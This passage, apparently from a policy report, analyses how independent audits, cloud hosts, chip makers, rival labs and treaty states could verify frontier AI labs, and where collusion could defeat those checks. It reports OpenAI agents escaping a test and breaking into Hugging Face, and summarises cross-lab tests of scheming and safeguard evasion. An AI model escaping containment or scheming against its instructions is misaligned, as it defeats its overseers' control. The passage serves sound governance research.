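| AAL-4 | Continuous | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

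In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor can query several versions of the model but takes most of the lab's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the lab's own tests, interviews staff in several departments and checks that customers get the model it examined.

AAL-3 gives auditors full access to the weights and the authority to investigate anything. AAL-4 adds attestation from the chips and destructive tests of sample hardware, and is meant to provide enough confidence for a treaty. Neither was feasible in January 2026, and the table's forecasts for both assumed heavy investment soon.

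The audit levels available first depend most on one auditor's honesty. A single organization can carry out an AAL-1 audit, and one lead auditor takes responsibility for an AAL-2 audit. AAL-3 requires several auditors, paid by someone other than the lab, and assumes that at least one is honest and competent. AAL-4 requires several teams, selected separately and with nothing important in common. Only the lab and its auditor therefore need to collude to produce a false result in an audit that a lab can buy today.

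### A promise to hire auditors by the end of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls. All three should report to an independent committee of the company's board.

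In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have the board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

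The Accord leaves the most important choices to the companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a lab design its safety controls and then certify them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and would benefit from rules that favor accredited firms. The criticism is still sound, because a lab could meet the deadline by hiring the most lenient firm it could find.

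The board committee could help if only it, and not the managers whose work is under review, could choose or dismiss the auditor. Listed companies in the United States already give this job to a committee of independent directors. But directors owe their loyalty to the company, so they can protect the auditor better against pressure from an anxious product team than against pressure over a decision that would cost the whole company billions.

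### What the law requires

State laws go further than the Accord, although they are mostly at an early stage. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures, describes new laws in three states:

| State | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access and on publishing the results |
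| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from the work |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Has a state commission study how to license auditors and recommend legislation |

The Illinois law requires labs to be audited, which weakens a lab's threat to go without an audit. But a lab can still shop for a friendly auditor unless the law also controls the choice. California's register could make such control possible, since a state has to know who is qualified before it can assign auditors at random.

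California's earlier law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies more on companies' own disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to outside evaluations, to the extent they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that Meta had not signed.

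CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. A separate discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

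### Ties between evaluators and labs

Critics of today's evaluators worry about personal connections as much as money. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, took part in the outside investigation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to join METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider groups like METR too close to the top labs, and some critics object to their links with effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risks.

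METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people from the labs are well qualified to evaluate models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier models full time. People keep moving between the labs and the organizations that study them. *Trust but Verify* lists 13 authors and five advisers, and since then one author has moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI.

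METR refuses money from labs, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs a lab's permission to examine the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can discourage evaluators from publishing findings that might lose them their access. A law guaranteeing access would therefore help a nonprofit like METR more than a new way of paying for audits.

A company that controls access can limit an audit even when the auditors are honest, which reduces its need for a lenient auditor. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the Hugging Face investigation, in which three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

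Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors to find out what auditors lose when they can't look inside a model. In one task, the auditor had to detect when a developer reported a model's response to a different input instead of its real response. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive. In another task, measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, having many queries and a larger auditing network mattered more. Both tasks used small classifiers, so the results are only suggestive for frontier systems. But they imply that a lab can't make up for withholding access just by allowing more queries, at least if the auditor suspects manipulation.

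In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors would make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also runs a consultancy, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expected commercial motives to influence what the company removed.

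Chiodo and Edwards may both gain from demand for other kinds of advice. So may Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients and told Curi that many existing evaluations lack critical components. But their objections do not depend on these interests. Embedded auditors get the access that the Hugging Face investigators lacked, although they must work among the people they judge. Short postings would limit friendships between auditors and lab staff, but would expose the lab's secrets to more auditors.

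### When the auditor talks to rivals

A lab that shows an auditor its weights, training methods and security plans has to trust the auditor not to pass them on. Leaks are harder to deter than lenient audits because they are harder to detect. If a secret is worth $50 million to a rival and the chance of detection is 1%, the combined penalty for the auditor and the rival has to exceed $5 billion to deter a leak.

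Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" studies confidential information and takes no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. Auditors could also work at the lab's offices or on monitored computers, and different auditors could examine different parts of the lab. Enclaves could let an auditor test a model without being able to copy it, but none of these measures can stop an auditor from remembering a training method.

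Efforts to make auditors more independent of one lab can tie them to others. Financial auditors commonly have to take special care when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor that worked only for the six companies in the Accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from every client and know the secrets of all six. It could stay below the threshold by taking on other kinds of clients, but a specialist group with scarce skills might then have to neglect the work it does best.

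Shares create a similar problem. An auditor who owns shares in the lab gains from leniency, while one who owns shares in a rival gains from harsh findings and leaks. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the lab they audit. A complete rule would also have to cover shares in the lab's competitors.

Rival labs can also audit each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's models, and Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs do the same. Since no lab would want to show a competitor its weights, such reviews will probably be limited to asking the model questions and reading its answers, from which a competitor can learn little more than a customer could.

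### Testing the remedies

When auditors are assigned at random, a reputation for leniency no longer wins them clients. This works only if the lab can't get around the draw. If a regulator offers five names and lets the lab reject three for conflicts of interest, the lab can keep its two favorites, and the draw decides only between them. The regulator should therefore judge conflicts itself. In a small field, the lab could also build relationships with every likely auditor in advance. A lab that hasn't chosen its auditor will also worry more about leaks, and may demand that the auditor work inside an enclave or at the lab's offices.

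If a central fund pays auditors, their pay no longer depends on whether the client is satisfied. Cost would not be a serious obstacle, since annual AAL-2 audits of all six companies in the Accord would total about $6 million at $1 million each. Brundage and colleagues mention possible sources of money including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors and a levy on the industry. Insurers have a strong reason to want an accurate report, since they pay if the risk is greater than it seemed. But they care about losses they have insured, which may exclude the largest catastrophes. If an industry body ran the levy, the labs would collectively control the money.

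Rotation, or changing auditors at fixed intervals, limits friendships between auditors and clients and brings in someone with no reason to defend earlier reports. But Gujarat's three-year limit was already in force when 29% of audits contained false passes. As long as the client picks the next auditor, leniency still helps an auditor win the job. Rotation also exposes confidential work to more firms, since a lab that changed auditors every three years would have shown its work to four of them within a decade. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation after Enron, but Congress did not adopt it for audit firms.

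Liability increases the penalty for a false report, but small auditors can't pay large penalties. METR employs a few dozen people, so a $1 billion fine would deter it no more than bankruptcy would. Insurance could cover a larger sum, but an insured auditor has less to lose from its mistakes. Most of the penalty therefore has to fall on the lab. Liability can also make honest auditors too cautious, for example by leading them to accept only narrow questions they are sure to get right. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings is cheaper. It also targets the individuals in charge, whose interests can differ from the firm's, as they did at Andersen. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that such signatures have improved financial audits.

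Overseeing auditors makes false reports more likely to be detected. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. If it repeated 20% of audits, as in Gujarat, and always recognized a false report, the penalty needed to deter a $50 million bargain would fall from $1 billion to $250 million. Gujarat's regulator had the power to remove dishonest auditors long before the experiment, but that power had little effect while nobody repeated the measurements. An oversight body that only reviewed auditors' paperwork might do no better. It would also see many labs' secrets, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

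When several auditors examine the same lab, a false result becomes less likely but a leak becomes more likely, as happens when more workers re-run a computation. Suppose each auditor may publish its own findings and, independently of the others, has a 30% chance of being lenient and a 5% chance of leaking.

| Number of auditors | Chance that all are lenient | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
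| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 23% |

Adding a second auditor removes far more leniency than adding any later one, and little remains after the third. These figures are too optimistic if the lab chooses all the auditors, because it can choose the same kind each time. They are also too optimistic if the auditors share a funder or if each assumes the others have done the difficult work.

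Laffont and Martimort showed in 1999 that splitting information between two regulators can limit capture, because each knows less and therefore has less to sell. An AI lab could likewise let one auditor examine its training data and another its security. Neither auditor could leak everything, but a lenient one could still hide any problems in its own half. A regulator worried about leniency should have more than one auditor examine the most dangerous questions, such as whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and divide the rest among them.

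To copy the Gujarat system most closely, a public agency would draw auditors from a register like California's, pay them from a levy and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests without notice. Government institutes could supply the second team. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, more than METR and Apollo Research combined. But a lab in another country might refuse to admit the institute, and under a voluntary agreement like the Accord, even an American lab could turn away an auditor it had not chosen.

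## How separate labs, cloud companies and chip makers are

Like auditors, cloud companies and chip makers have financial ties to the lab. They sell to labs, invest in them and often train competing models. Two companies with different owners may therefore both gain from the same false result.

### Who owns, hosts and supplies whom

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made its ties to Amazon and Google unusually easy to trace. Amazon expected to own 14.7% of the company after the listing, and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at the listing at $1.3 trillion, which would make the stakes worth about $191 billion and $178 billion.

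These shares generally carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their holders as mainly "strategic business partners". The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Amazon and Google therefore can't give Anthropic orders, but they gain when its value rises.

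Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Parameter puts Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years. Google has also promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in new investment, and Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) notes that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A bad safety report that drove customers away could therefore also cost Anthropic some of its funding.

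In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Anthropic also rents computers from a direct rival, SpaceX, which now owns Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI built. InterCapital values that contract at up to $45 billion.

OpenAI has similar ties. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of its for-profit company, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In February 2026, OpenAI announced investments of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. AMD has given OpenAI the right to buy up to about 10% of AMD's shares for almost nothing as OpenAI installs AMD's chips, so a lab could come to own part of a company whose processors produce the attestations for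 enclaves.

| Company | Roles | Has invested in | Major suppliers of computing or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Lab, host, chip designer | Anthropic, OpenAI | Nvidia |
| Google | Lab, host, chip designer | Anthropic, SpaceX | Nvidia, Broadcom |
| Microsoft | Lab, host, chip designer | OpenAI, Anthropic | Nvidia, AMD |
| Nvidia | Chip designer, lab | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | – |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Lab, host | – | Nvidia |
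| Meta | Lab, host for its own models, chip designer | – | Nvidia |
| OpenAI | Lab | – | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD |
| Anthropic | Lab | – | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX |

### A three-server test with real companies

Suppose an evaluator splits a test among servers run by the three largest American cloud companies, and any two servers together can rebuild the secrets or determine the score. The evaluator would want at least two of the companies to have no reason to favor the lab.

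| Lab under test | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Operators with no stake in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shareholder | Shareholder | Shareholder | 0 |
| OpenAI | Shareholder | Shareholder | No stake | 1 |
| Google | No stake | No stake | The lab itself | 2 |
| SpaceX | No stake | No stake | Shareholder | 2 |
| Meta | No stake | No stake | No stake | 3 |

For Anthropic and OpenAI, two or more of the operators would profit from a flattering score. Amazon, for example, would lose about $9.6 billion on paper if a bad result cut Anthropic's value by 5%. If Amazon had a 5% chance of being caught, only a penalty of more than about $190 billion would deter it from hiding the result. Its cloud business takes in more than $100 billion a year, so losing its customers' trust could conceivably cost that much. Fear of losing that trust does less to protect the evaluator's questions, because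 two operators can compare their shares of the questions without leaving evidence.

The ownership ties that make a company a worse judge of a lab's model also give it a reason to keep the model's weights safe, since a theft would reduce the value of its stake. Amazon and Microsoft own no part of Google and train competing models, so they look like good judges of a Google model but bad guardians of its weights. Under the two-of-three rule, they could rebuild those weights together. Google would probably refuse this arrangement, and the evaluator would have to look for operators that neither own labs nor compete with them, such as universities, though few universities have the machines to run a frontier model this way.

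### A host and a chip maker with real names

Enclave schemes rely on just two companies, the host and the chip maker, not colluding with each other. The table shows who would have to collude to break an enclave running one of Anthropic's models, assuming the chips could support such an enclave. Most of these machines also contain other makers' processors, which the table leaves out because they add no protection.

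| Machine | Host | Designer of the AI chip | Companies needed to break the enclave | Shareholders in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud with its own chips | Amazon | Amazon | 1 | Amazon |
| Google's cloud with its own chips | Google | Google, with Broadcom | 1 | Google |
| Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Nvidia | 2 | Both |
| Colossus | SpaceX | Nvidia | 2 | Nvidia |

When Amazon or Google uses its own chips, the cloud company and the chip maker are the same company, so there is no second company that could refuse to collude. 24/7 Wall St.'s *$960 Billion* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's cloud provider, chip supplier and shareholder, and presents this as good news for investors. This overlap gives an evaluator a reason to ask for a different machine.

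Nvidia's shares in Anthropic give it little reason to collude. Its data-center business took in $75 billion in one quarter, so even if its $10 billion investment has tripled in value, the stake is worth only about five weeks of sales. Helping one host forge attestations would put all those sales at risk. An evaluator using Nvidia's chips in Microsoft's cloud therefore gets real but imperfect separation. SpaceX's Colossus gives more, because SpaceX has no stake in Anthropic and competes with it. Anthropic might not want a rival to host a test of its secret weights, though it already pays SpaceX for computing.

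### What a cloud could report

A cloud company could also act as a witness. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of large training runs, check customers' claims about those runs, and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks have similar duties to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

A cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips they rent and for how long, without reading any of their code or data. It can also measure how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running it, and to estimate the total computation. For example, 40,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at a third of full speed for 90 days, perform about 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 executive order required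 American labs to report training runs above that size, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

These records don't show what data the lab used or whether it ran a safety test. To check such details, the cloud would need access to the lab's code and data, or the lab would have to prove them from inside an enclave.

A lab can also divide its work among several cloud companies. If Anthropic spread a run of 10²⁶ operations evenly over its four hosts, each would see only a quarter of it. Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring how fast a customer can compute, as well as how much it computes in total, and letting clouds share some information without exposing the customer's secrets. Such sharing would require close cooperation between competing clouds.

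Cloud companies also have a reason to overlook suspicious activity by labs. Where a lab and its cloud provider are one company or close partners, Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude" on false reports. Their examples were OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, and both pairs have signed much larger contracts since. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon averages about $11 billion a year. Amazon would not need a bribe to describe a suspicious run as ordinary use, because it would already want to keep Anthropic's business, much as an auditor wants to keep a client.

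A long contract makes it harder for a lab to leave in protest if its compute provider reports it. The Colossus deal, however, lets either side withdraw with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore lose Anthropic's business soon after reporting it, but the report would also damage a competitor of SpaceX.

Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in their own data centers, so a report from the host would come from the lab itself. Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny in such cases, including spot checks, whistleblower protections and a register of advanced chips. They also suggest using competition law to limit the partnerships most likely to lead to collusion.

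### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Competing labs might be better witnesses than suppliers are. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models without needing the weights, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the interface that ordinary developers use. Each lab relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

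In one test, OpenAI tried to trick models into revealing a password they had been given to protect. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to attempts to talk them out of their safety training. On factual questions without web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, or secretly working against their instructions.

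Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the best behaved of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither lab found a seriously misaligned model.

The exercise showed that competitors can publish unwelcome facts about each other. But each lab chose its own questions and graded the answers, and OpenAI warned against exact comparisons. In one OpenAI test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI corrected mistakes made by its automatic grader. A lab that wanted to make a rival look better or worse could have left such mistakes uncorrected.

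The stakes were also low, because customers were already using all the models. Outsiders could repeat many of the tests, although not with the safeguards relaxed. If the model were unreleased, the rival would have more to hide, and outsiders would have less to compare. The check would also depend on continued access. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon after the exercise, in a dispute over terms of use.

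### Would a rival speak up?

A lab that exposes a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model may win some of the competitor's customers. But it may also frighten the public, bring stricter rules for everyone and provoke the competitor into publishing flaws in return.

If a scandal lowered the value of every AI company by 1%, a lab worth $1.3 trillion would lose $13 billion. It would do better to keep quiet about a competitor's misconduct unless it expected to gain more than that by winning the competitor's customers. A lab worth $50 billion would lose only $500 million. A smaller lab is therefore a better witness against a large lab than another large lab is, although it may have less skill and less access. Google has a further reason to keep quiet about Anthropic, because it owns Anthropic shares that would lose value.

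Labs can keep quiet for these reasons without agreeing to, so a rival's check could be useless even if the non-collusion assumption is literally true.

Labs' interests sometimes differ. A lab with good safety practices may welcome strict rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against a standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wanted. A secret pact among all the big labs therefore seems unlikely, but a pact between two of them would be enough to undermine the checks they run on each other.

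### How a safety check can resemble a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal whatever its effects, but weigh the harms and benefits of most other agreements. If two labs tell each other about a new way to defeat their safeguards, both can protect against it, which benefits customers. But if they exchange prices, release dates or plans for new data centers, they can use that information to avoid competing.

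Verification often requires labs to share the kind of information that is more likely to raise suspicion of collusion. To check that a rival is keeping to a limit on training, a lab has to know how much computing the rival uses. Cartels need the same kind of information about their members. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels tend to fail when members can cheat in secret, for example by cutting prices. Monitoring devices that let labs verify a shared limit on training would also let a cartel detect members who produced more than they had agreed to.

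In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down AI development. The alleged victims are paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company wouldn't wait for one. Whatever its merits, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even open cooperation on safety.

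AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's reply, which implies that the companies want to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already be used to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from harmful cooperation.

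A broad antitrust exemption would weaken every scheme that relies on labs or cloud companies not to collude, because it would lower the legal risk of making deals and give executives more occasions to make them. A narrow exemption could cover test results, methods of attack and safety incidents, but exclude prices, customers and release dates. Labs could also report their computing use to a government office, which would tell the other labs only whether each had kept to the computing limit. If the government also set the limit, the labs would not need to negotiate it among themselves.

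### A standards body run by the labs

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to test frontier models. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the labs' later talks to that essay. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

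Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to do so by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The labs first wanted federal oversight. They went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. As of late September, nobody had explained how the body would enforce its rules.

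The labs' proposed AI body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by fees from its members. But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. The AI body would have no such supervisor. Unless a law required labs to belong, a member could leave rather than accept a bad result.

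The body's power to certify auditors is the greatest risk. A lab that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, but a rival can still hire someone stricter. If the labs jointly decide who may work as an auditor, they can keep strict auditors out everywhere. If the body decided by majority vote, two of the three founders could do this, and Google owns part of Anthropic.

Self-regulation could still help with technical work, such as a common format for incident reports. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, draws a similar lesson from finance, where self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs mandatory repairs and a way to report failures to others. An industry body that couldn't require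 repairs or publish failures would give the public little reason to trust its certificates.

### When one government gives the orders

Companies collude voluntarily only if each expects to gain. But a court or government can order them to cooperate even if they all object, and may forbid them to tell their customers. Rivalry between the companies doesn't prevent this, and a company that obeys a lawful order is unlikely to be fined or sued for it in its home country.

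Heim and colleagues give examples from China and the United States. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to help with intelligence work when directed. In 2022 the American government used its foreign surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. The 2018 CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American cloud companies store abroad, so moving a server to another country does not put its data out of reach if the operator is still American.

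Orders to hand over data are common, but orders to falsify something are much harder to obtain. In 2016 the FBI won a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the order publicly, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply. An order to forge an attestation or a test score would go even further. Compulsion therefore threatens the secrecy of the weights and the questions more than the accuracy of the result, at least in countries where companies can challenge the government in court.

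Companies also help governments without being ordered to. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that technology companies act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland" in cyberattacks between states. Heim and colleagues contrast this with 2022, when Microsoft helped defend Ukraine's government networks and SpaceX gave the country free satellite internet. Stan reports that the six companies in the White House Accord settled their December 2026 deadlines at a meeting with a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. Those commitments are public and concern safety, but the same officials would know whom to contact with other requests.

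Every company in the table of ownership and supply ties is American. Three servers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google therefore count as one party if the US government orders the companies to combine their shares of the weights. If any two shares are enough to rebuild the weights, replacing Google with a European company would not protect them, because the government could still order Amazon and Microsoft to combine theirs. If all three shares were needed, a single operator beyond the government's reach would be enough to protect the weights.

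## States and international inspectors

A treaty can spread keys, monitoring devices and inspections among several states, so that no single government can order everyone involved to cheat. This works only if the states act independently. Alliances, common suppliers and ties between intelligence services can make several of them behave as one.

### Seven keys and a bloc of four

Suppose seven states each hold a key for approving software updates to the monitoring devices in each other's data centers. The devices install an update only if four states have signed it, so the scheme nominally tolerates three corrupt states. Suppose also that, over the life of the treaty, each government has a 10% chance of being willing to sign a harmful update, such as one that would let a favored lab hide a training run. Assume that the members of a bloc all follow their leader.

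| How the states divide | Chance that four would sign a harmful update |
|---|---|
| Seven independent states | 0.3% |
| A bloc of three and four independent states | 3.4% |
| A bloc of four and three independent states | 10% |

If one government decides for a bloc of four states, it can supply all the signatures an update needs. It can also block every update, because the other three states can't reach four signatures without the bloc, so their keys give them no power. Even a bloc of three, one short of the threshold, makes a harmful update more than ten times as likely as it would be among independent states. If the seven states held shares of a model's weights instead of signing keys, a bloc of four could rebuild the weights, and the others might never find out.

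Requiring five signatures would mean a bloc of four needed another state to join it, which would cut the risk from the bloc to 2.7%. But any three states could then block security fixes for everyone. Specifying who has to sign may help more. If every update needs the signatures of two rivals, such as the United States and China, a harmful one normally gets through only if both want it.

### Rivals as counterparts

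Two rivals have little reason to help each other break a treaty, because whichever cheats gains an advantage over the other. Baker and colleagues extend this argument to states with weak intelligence services. Such a state might trust the United States to catch Chinese violations and China to catch American ones, since each would be acting in its own interest. The two rivals would have to collude to deceive the third state.

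Argentina and Brazil applied this idea in 1991 when, after years of nuclear rivalry, they set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors examine the other's sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects both countries, which guards against the two colluding to hide something.

Rival states sometimes keep each other's secrets. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. American officials knew but kept quiet, partly because they feared the public would demand a wider war. In 1962 the United States privately promised the Soviet Union that it would remove American nuclear missiles from Turkey, and both governments hid the promise from most of NATO.

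The same could happen under an AI treaty. Suppose the United States and China each discover a small secret training run by the other. If either goes public, the other will retaliate, and a treaty that both still want may collapse. Both might therefore stay silent without discussing it, and other states would see two reports of no violations. A large violation would be harder to ignore, because it could change the balance of power.

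States are also reluctant to make formal accusations. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power.

A rival state's accusation may be wrong. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, but found no stockpiles after invading. A third state therefore needs evidence it can check itself, which intelligence agencies often can't provide without exposing their sources.

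### A Swiss company with secret owners

A neutral party has less reason to protect or accuse either side, but someone may buy or infiltrate it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, and Switzerland's neutrality made the company look trustworthy to them. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, confirms that American and German intelligence jointly owned the company from 1970. Crypto AG exported machines with weak encryption that its owners could break.

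The Germans left the operation in 1993, but the Americans continued it. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* quotes an intelligence expert who says one reason the Germans left was Iran's arrest of a Crypto AG representative in 1992. German intelligence allegedly paid $1 million for his release.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service found out about Crypto AG in the fall of 1993 but did not stop its exports. It gathered technical details so that it could read the messages too, and the Americans later agreed to give it lasting access. According to Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), only the head of the service and at most two other employees knew. Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned the company, although another part of the government already knew. The committee that investigated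 the case concluded that the Swiss authorities share responsibility for what Crypto AG did.

Anyone who relied on the Swiss government to keep a Swiss supplier honest was therefore mistaken from 1993 at the latest. The case also shows how hard it can be to identify a bloc. According to Electrospaces, code-breaking agencies from Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had worked together since 1976 in the Maximator alliance. Among other things, they exchanged details of Crypto AG's weakened encryption. Sweden was officially non-aligned at the time, and the alliance did not become public until 2020.

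The committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect and even influence the designs. But buying from a Swiss company was not enough to protect Swiss buyers. According to the Swiss broadcaster SRF, another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold less secure machines to federal agencies and to the bank UBS. The Defense Ministry took steps to fix the problem after discovering it.

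If the seven states in the example all bought devices for storing their keys from one such company, its secret owner might be able to copy the keys and sign any update. The threshold of four would then give no protection, however independent the states were. Each state would be safer if it built its own device or at least inspected the design and a sample of the finished devices.

### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

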